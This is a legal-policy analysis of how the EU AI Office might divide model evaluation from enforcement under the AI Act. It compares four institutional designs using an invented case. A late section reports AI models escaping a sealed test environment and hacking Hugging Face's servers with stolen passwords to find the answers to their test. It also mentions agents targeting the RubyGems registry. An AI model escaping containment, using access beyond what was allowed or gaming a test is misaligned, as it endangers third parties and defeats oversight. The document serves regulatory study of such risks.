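Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already gives everyone, including companies, the right to have EU institutions handle their affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. According to the Court of Justice, impartiality requires that the officials handling a case are not personally biased and that the institution offers enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias. A company relying on the second requirement does not have to prove that anyone was actually biased.

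The Court applied that requirement to scientific experts in the *August Wolff* case in 2019. The EU's medicines agency had assessed a hormone cream, and the lead assessor worked for the German authority already in a legal dispute with the manufacturer over the same product. The Court annulled the Commission's decision on the cream because the procedure had not offered sufficient guarantees of impartiality.

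The right does not oblige the Commission to separate evaluation from enforcement. In competition law, the Commission has long both investigated companies and fined them. The Court has accepted this because the EU courts can review the fines in full. Those courts can also cancel, reduce or increase fines under the AI Act.

Separating evaluation from enforcement for the sake of fairness would therefore go further than the law requires. People who suspect that a company broke the rules tend to read ambiguous evidence as confirmation, and the results of model tests are often ambiguous. The person who designed a test is also badly placed to judge whether it was a good one. A provider is thus more likely to get a fair decision if someone else considers whether the result proves an infringement.

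One objection is that two people who answer to the same director may share the same bias. Another is that a new investigator needs time to learn the case, and Article 41 also requires a decision within a reasonable time. Supporters can reply that a new investigator often catches mistakes even under the same director, and that a penalty for past conduct can usually wait a few months. This reply is fairly convincing for fines, but less so if the delay also holds up urgent repairs to a dangerous model.

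Fairness is a good reason to have different people evaluate a model and prepare the penalty, but not to withhold the evaluators' findings from the people preparing the penalty. A new investigator cannot judge a test without the raw results and the evaluator's doubts about them. The European Securities and Markets Authority gives a new investigator the whole file, which fits the fairness argument much better than an information barrier does.

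### The dispute over outside experts

The Commission's draft rules for choosing outside experts to evaluate models, published in March 2026, drew criticism from both industry and campaigners.

CCIA Europe objected to the scientific panel's role because the draft allowed the Commission to appoint panel members directly as evaluators. A scientist could therefore help to raise an alert about a model and then test whether the alert was justified, which CCIA Europe saw as a risk to impartiality. It wanted experts who were independent of the Commission and selected through open procurement, and a formal way for providers to object. It also feared that an expert who evaluated several competitors might leak one company's secrets to another.

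The Future of Life Institute was more worried about experts' ties to AI companies. Uuk noted that the European Medicines Agency checks for industry jobs held in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks about interests from the previous five. The draft covered contracts over the previous 12 months and left out research funding, access to computing power and seats on advisory boards. Uuk wanted experts to have no current ties to any provider and to wait 12 months after an evaluation before taking a job with one.

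Despite these demands, Uuk proposed letting experts come straight from AI companies until 2 August 2028, because so few others have the necessary skills. For the two years before that date, the Commission would consider only an expert's ties to the company whose model it was evaluating. From then on, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would disqualify an expert.

In July 2026 the Commission adopted parts of both sets of demands in Articles 3 and 4 of the final regulation:

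| Demand | Made by | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| No direct appointments from the scientific panel | CCIA Europe | Rejected. Article 4(2) allows them. |
| Experts independent of the Commission | CCIA Europe | Rejected. Article 3 tests independence from AI companies. |
| A way for providers to object | CCIA Europe | Partly met. Providers may submit "reasoned observations". |
| Limits on evaluating several competitors | CCIA Europe | Partly met. The Commission must consider an expert's earlier evaluations and contracts with other providers. |
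| Binding security rules | CCIA Europe | Mostly met. Experts must commit to security protocols. |
| Declarations of interest | Uuk | Met, though Article 3 does not itself require publication. |
| Removal of experts who lose their independence | Uuk | Partly met. The Commission may remove them but does not have to. |
| Automatic exclusion for recent ties | Uuk | Rejected. The Commission must only take such ties into account. |
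| A waiting period before joining a provider | Uuk | Rejected. |

Providers' new right to object is narrow. The Commission may end an expert's appointment on the basis of a provider's observations only if those observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. The criteria include independence from AI companies, but do not exclude someone for having supported an alert. The provision on ending appointments also refers to the wrong paragraph for the observations, which may lead to legal arguments.

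CCIA Europe also argued that the AI Act does not task the panel with conducting evaluations. This is true of the panel as a body, but Article 92 allows the Commission to choose individual experts from it to conduct them. CCIA Europe was effectively asking the Commission to give up an option that legislators had provided.

Its concern about impartiality was still reasonable. Under the final rules, one panel member could support an alert, evaluate the model for the Commission and then advise on the measures to take. Articles 3 and 4 do not prevent this, and a provider fined later could make an argument similar to the cream manufacturer's. The Commission can easily avoid the risk by choosing one of the panel's other 59 members, if one of them has the right expertise.

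### Too few experts to divide

Even people who want more independent evaluators accept that there are few to choose from. Uuk's exception for people from industry is one sign of this. Nguyen and colleagues call people who can test advanced models the scarcest resource. Petropoulos and Reddel describe talent as the AI Office's main bottleneck, and contrast the Office's early vacancies with Britain's institute, which in less than three months hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies.

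Zenner and Koomen provide a rough measure of the shortage. They assume that a regulator needs ten staff for each company it supervises, a ratio taken from the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. They count 10 to 14 companies in the field covering AI models and data processing, so their target is 140 staff. The AI Safety unit has about 40 people, or three to four for each company. If the Commission divided them equally between evaluation and investigation, each side would have at most two people per company.

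The ratio may exaggerate the need, since a bank supervisor has to learn each bank's accounts separately, while a good test for cyberattack skills works on many models. Some of the 140 would also enforce data law. But even half that number would be well above what the unit has now.

Separation would also duplicate work. Two teams would have to learn how the same model behaves, and the company might have to provide access twice. If investigators could not use the evaluators' results, the Commission would have to pay for some tests again. Each extra copy of a model's weights or of a dangerous test result would give thieves another target.

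The AI Office can buy some of the missing expertise. It planned a €9.08 million tender for outside help, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the six contracts cover specific systemic risks, such as cyber offence and loss of control, and the sixth covers software for testing AI agents. But contractors compete for the same specialists, and their work is meant to support compliance monitoring as well as risk assessment. The tender therefore adds capacity without separating evaluation from enforcement. Zenner and Koomen also warn that regulators without enough experts of their own come to depend on outsiders who may have undisclosed ties to the companies.

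Supporters of ring-fencing can reply that the shortage is temporary. Uuk expects the field to have matured by August 2028, which is also the Commission's deadline for reviewing the AI Office's resources. If Uuk is right, the shortage is a reason to postpone a full separation and start with measures that need few people, such as barring the person who evaluates a model from also leading the penalty case.

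### The case for closer integration

Some critics want the Commission's teams to work together more closely. In 2026, the think tank Interface proposed linking the AI Office with the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, according to Uuk's October newsletter. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act increasingly apply to the same companies. Euronews has reported that the EU placed ChatGPT under its strictest digital safety rules, so one Commission team may now examine the chatbot and another the model behind it.

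According to Zenner and Koomen, the AI Office and the teams that enforce the EU's platform laws have struggled to coordinate on shared problems such as deepfakes. They see this as evidence that keeping enforcement inside the Commission does not make it coherent. The same problem could equally support Interface's approach, because the teams might only need shared staff and files. Zenner and Koomen also describe a proposal by Ryan and colleagues for a taskforce of senior officials from the relevant departments, which would need no new legislation.

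Closer integration is compatible with some forms of ring-fencing. The AI Office's evaluators could develop tests with the Digital Services Act team without taking part in decisions on fines. The Commission could also promise not to use companies' voluntary statements against them, and apply that promise to a joint team. A full information barrier would be much harder to combine with integration, because every team that joined the work would need its own rules on which results it could see. Without an exception for dangerous findings, the barrier could also prevent the AI Office from acting on them.

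## What the Office could do with a finding under each design

An information barrier or an outside institute would slow the Commission's response to a dangerous model, and could keep the people who prepare fines from learning of a provider's breach. A separate evaluation body that shared everything it found would change much less. This section illustrates these effects with an invented case and partly checks them against a real one, the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026.

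### An invented case

On 1 March 2027, in this invented case, evaluators from the AI Safety unit finish testing a very capable model that is already on the EU market. The provider agreed to the test voluntarily, so it is not a formal evaluation under Article 92. The evaluators learn two things:

- **The attack result.** The model breaks into a realistic copy of a power company's network in 2 of 20 attempts, without human help.
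- **The missing test.** The provider shared a folder of logs to help set up the test. In it the evaluators find a similar safety test that the model failed before release. The provider left this test out of its safety report to the Office and out of the technical documentation that the Act requires.

The attack result shows a dangerous capability, which is not necessarily a breach because the Act does not prohibit dangerous capabilities. The Act requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks, and this provider may have safeguards that stop ordinary users from launching such an attack. Omitting the test is a breach, although it harms nobody directly.

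The provider has a worldwide annual turnover of €10 billion. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives a ceiling of 3% of turnover, so the maximum fine is 0.03 × €10 billion = €300 million. The missing test exposes the provider to that maximum immediately if it acted intentionally or negligently. The attack result exposes it to that maximum only if it neglected its duty to reduce the risk, or later refuses access or ignores a request for measures. A real fine for one omitted test would probably be far below €300 million.

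### The present arrangement

Under the current design, both findings could reach enforcers the same day, because the AI Safety unit tests models and monitors compliance. The attack result would justify a formal evaluation on the ground of systemic risk, and the missing test would justify a request for information under Article 91.

The Commission would still have to repeat the attack test, because it can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after a formal evaluation has raised serious concern, and a voluntary test does not count as one. The Act does not attach this condition to the harsher requests to restrict or withdraw a model. In an emergency the Commission could perhaps make one of those requests without a formal evaluation, but the provider would surely object.

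The missing test needs less work. The Commission already has the log, and nothing in the 2026 procedural regulation prevents it from using documents that a company volunteered. Under Article 9(2), anyone who volunteers documents in penalty proceedings agrees that the Commission may include them when it gives access to the file. The lawyers would probably still request the log formally, along with emails about the decision to leave out the test, because they have to prove intention or negligence.

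Most of the delay would come from these formal steps. Before a formal evaluation, the Commission must consult the AI Board, adopt a decision on access and give the provider time to comply. Information requests can also take two rounds. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (26 August 2026), a provider that does not answer risks a fine only after the Commission sends a further request.

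The Commission can act faster with interim measures, but these require both urgency and an apparent infringement. In the invented case, the attack result shows the urgency and the missing test is the apparent infringement, so the Commission is in a much stronger position if the same people know about both.

### An internal barrier with a gateway

In this design, the Commission divides the AI Safety unit into evaluators and investigators. A barrier prevents information the evaluators gain in voluntary exchanges from reaching the investigators or the Regulation and Compliance unit, but a gateway lets through findings of serious danger.

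The attack result reaches the enforcers as soon as somebody judges it serious enough to pass through the gateway, perhaps within a week. They can then order a formal evaluation, whose results they must be allowed to see. In this case, the barrier does little more than delay their response.

The evaluators keep the information about the missing test, which weakens the case for interim measures. The enforcers know that the model is dangerous but have no obvious infringement to cite. They could argue that a provider who releases such a model with weak safeguards has apparently failed to reduce a systemic risk. The provider could reply that a capability is not an infringement and that its safeguards work. The gateway would have to let through any fact that the Commission needs for urgent action, including evidence of a breach, to avoid this problem.

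The enforcers might still find the missing test on their own. If they formally request all the provider's cyberattack tests, the provider must either hand over the failed one or risk a fine of up to €300 million for an incomplete answer. This could take months, but the delay would be unlikely to prevent the fine, since the Commission has five years to impose it.

### A separate evaluation body in the Commission

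The evaluators could instead work in another Commission department, such as the Joint Research Centre, and send all their findings to the AI Office. The enforcers would learn of both the attack result and the missing test, and could use the same powers in response as they can now.

The handover would cause the delay. A separate body would want to check its results and write a report before sending anything, which might take a few weeks. The lawyers would then have questions about the method. The Commission could shorten the delay by requiring the body to report dangerous results immediately, even preliminary ones.

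As under the present arrangement, the Office would have to gather the same material again to meet formal requirements. But because the body belongs to the Commission, its scientists could also run the formal evaluation, using the equipment and test they already had. Repeating the test might then take days once the provider had granted access.

### An outside institute that reports only through a qualified alert

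In the last design, an institute outside the Commission tests the model and promises the provider not to pass anything to the AI Office except through a qualified alert. Only the scientific panel can send such an alert, so the institute would have to persuade the panel, and its agreement with the provider would have to let it show the panel the evidence.

At least 31 of the 60 members would then have to support the alert. The panel had held only two regular meetings by the end of November 2026, the second on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It also held a special meeting in October, so it can meet sooner when something is urgent. Even so, an alert might easily take a month. The Office would then have two weeks to decide what to do.

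The attack result fits a qualified alert well if the panel sees a concrete risk at EU level, but the missing test does not, because a gap in a company's paperwork is not such a risk. The panel could mention the missing test among the facts, though an institute that had promised discretion would probably prefer to leave it out.

The Commission would have neither the logs nor the raw results, so it would have to gather everything again. Hiring the institute to repeat the test formally would save time, but its experts would then work on the Commission's behalf and could no longer keep their findings from it. The institute's original testing agreement might also count against the experts, as a recent contract with the provider. The AI Office's workshop on the independence of outside evaluators led to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose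 AI models*.

### The four designs compared

The times in the table are estimates, except for the Office's two-week deadline after an alert.

| Design | Attack result reaches enforcers | Missing test reaches enforcers | Powers it opens | What the Commission gathers again | Main source of delay | Maximum fine in view at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | At once | At once | Formal evaluation, information request, possibly interim measures | Attack test, plus documents on why the provider left out the failed test | AI Board consultation and access decision | €300 million |
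| Barrier with a gateway | Within about a week | Only if a formal request reveals it | Formal evaluation and information request, with interim measures harder to justify | Attack test, and the missing test from scratch | Opening the gateway, then the same steps as now | None until the missing test or another breach comes to light |
| Separate body in the Commission | After a few weeks, or at once if urgent | With the same report | Same as now | Same as now, but the same scientists can do it | Writing and explaining the report | €300 million |
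| Outside institute | After a month or more, if the panel agrees | Only if the panel includes it in the alert | Formal evaluation or information request, if the Office acts on the alert | Everything | Persuading the panel, then up to two weeks at the Office | None, unless the alert covers the missing test |

The provider faces the same legal maximum fine in every row, but the enforcers are more likely under some designs than others to learn of the conduct that could lead to a fine.

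### Who judges that a danger is serious enough

The evaluators understand the attack result best, but they have a reason to withhold it from the enforcers, because the provider may not invite them back if they share it. The AI Office's director could decide whether to share it instead. But the director also oversees the enforcers, so asking for permission would already disclose the finding to the enforcement side.

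The test result may be hard to interpret. Two successes in 20 attempts is a rate of 10%, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An official who looked only at the 10% could think it tolerable and wrongly keep the gateway closed, and nobody on the other side would know there had been a decision to make.

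A vague threshold would make such mistakes more likely. The Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, but it is unclear how serious an incident must be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used it for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. Evaluators who wanted to keep a company's trust could read "serious danger" just as narrowly.

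The Commission could reduce the problem by listing in advance examples of findings that would open the gateway, such as any complete break-in to a realistic network without human help. It could also let either of two people open the gateway, for instance the lead evaluator and a scientist who does not deal with the company, and require both to agree before withholding a finding. The Office might lose some goodwill if it opened the gateway unnecessarily, but wrongly keeping it closed could leave a power company exposed to an attack that the Commission had foreseen.

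### Whether a tip may lead to a formal request

Information can cross a barrier even if no document does. Suppose an evaluator tells an investigator only that cyber tests from before the release are worth asking about. The investigator sends a formal request, the provider hands over the failed test, and the Commission has obtained the evidence lawfully.

EU competition law generally allows this. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), Commission inspectors investigating one suspected cartel had found signs of another. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could not use the information for a purpose outside the original inspection, but could open a new inquiry to check it. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court held that national authorities did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" about information they had received from the Commission but could not use as evidence. A court would probably take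 the same approach to the AI Act unless legislators wrote a stricter rule.

A stricter rule could forbid enforcers from acting on tips from evaluators. But enforcers might have made the same request without a tip, and a provider could challenge any request by claiming that an evaluator had prompted it. The Commission would then have to prove where the request came from.

Standard questions would make that proof much easier. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on systemic risk for those with the most capable models. If the Office regularly asked every such provider for all failed safety tests, it could show that it didn't need a tip to find the failed test in the invented case. But the provider would then gain little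 from the ban on tips, because the Office would get the same log through its standard question.

### Whether officials who know of a danger can be barred from acting

The Commission could lawfully tell its evaluators not to pass a finding to the people who prepare fines. The Act allows the Commission to impose fines but does not oblige it to, so a rule that gave up some fines would be a policy choice. A rule that stopped the Commission from acting on a danger revealed by the finding would be much harder to defend.

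In law, the Commission already has whatever information the AI Office's evaluators have. If the model attacked a real power company in April 2027, the Commission could hardly tell the European Parliament that it had not known. Victims might sue the EU for damages, and the Commission would suffer politically whether or not they won. They would probably struggle to win, because they would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect them, and the Act gives the Commission a lot of discretion.

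A workable rule would therefore bar officials from punishing the provider for what it disclosed but let them act to protect the public. The evaluators could tell the provider to repair its safeguards within days, and the Commission could request measures if it did not. A provider that ignored a formal request for measures could still be fined, up to the €300 million maximum, for refusing to act.

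Staff at an outside institute would face a worse version of the dilemma. They would know of the danger but have no power to order anything, and their agreement might prevent them from warning the people who have that power. An institute should not sign such an agreement without an exception for emergencies.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's servers. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. The models found previously unknown software flaws and used them with stolen passwords to look for the answers to the test they were taking.

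OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office. According to the unsigned news article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before going public. The official did not rule out a more formal response. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that Europe had met the hack with "silence".

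The Commission could not use its powers until they took effect on 2 August. Twenty-two days later, it sent the first requests for information. Commissioner Virkkunen told Euractiv that they covered how companies protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen said it did not send the security questions to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Voluntary talks therefore influenced who received a formal request in the first round.

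The same happened in the hacking cases. OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), as summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Somebody at the Office must have read the documents to judge them insufficient.

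The clearest sign of scientists and enforcers working together came in November, when the European Commission announced that, since a special meeting on 9 October, the scientific panel had contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their safety practices. Euronews had reported on requests to both companies by 14 October, so either the panel contributed its questions within five days or the Office sent more requests later.

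These scientists advise the Office from outside, and the Commission did not explain what its own evaluators contributed. The Commission chose Alessandro Abate as the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser in August, but its *AI Scientific Panel* page, last updated on 5 November, still listed him as a member. If the list is current, he supports the Office's own model testing while belonging to the panel that can send the Office alerts.

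By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a formal evaluation or a fine in either case. Its enforcement practice so far consists of written questions, and outsiders cannot tell how it would handle a test result in a penalty proceeding.

### Whether the Act covers testing before release

Constantin reported that lawyers argue the Act's exemption for research and testing before release puts laboratory tests out of the Commission's reach. Commissioner Virkkunen disagrees, at least in general terms. On 9 October she called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

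The Commission has good arguments on its side. In an analysis of another advanced model, summarised in The EU AI Act Newsletter, Farrell argued that the Act addresses the risk of cyberattacks throughout a model's life, including initial training, if the company plans to release the model in the EU. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) concluded that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty. Herbosch is a member of the scientific panel.

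The two models may also need separate answers. If Sol was already on the EU market when OpenAI ran the test, the exemption for testing before release should not cover it. The unreleased model is a harder case, and a company could stay within the exemption by testing only its next model. Fining OpenAI would also be difficult because the hack took place before the Commission had the power to impose fines. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that OpenAI's safeguards were still inadequate after 2 August.

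### What each design would have changed

Under all four designs, the enforcers would have learned of the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI reported it to the Office and then told the public. The Commission would still have had to wait until its powers began on 2 August to send a formal request, and whether the Act covers testing before release would still have been unsettled.

If an internal barrier had been in place and OpenAI had given its voluntary documents only to the evaluators, the enforcers could not have judged them insufficient. They would have had to send formal requests without knowing what the company had already supplied, or ask the evaluators whether the documents were good enough, and the answer would itself have passed information across the barrier. A gateway for serious danger would certainly have covered a real attack on another company, but it might not have covered the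 RubyGems incident, because OpenAI disputes that its agents tried to exploit anything there.

A separate evaluation body would probably have made little difference to the timing. It might have given the Office an independent technical account of the escape to use in its questions. The scientific panel partly did this in the autumn.

With an outside institute, the result would have depended on when it saw the models. An institute that tested them privately before July might have noticed that they tried to escape, but it could have told the Office only through the panel. The panel would then have had to decide whether an unreleased model in an American laboratory posed a concrete risk in the EU, and that is much harder to judge before a hack than after one. After the hack, an institute free to publish could have informed the Office without an alert from the panel. The nonprofit METR published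 its own investigation of the incident online on 26 August, where both the evaluators and the enforcers could read it.
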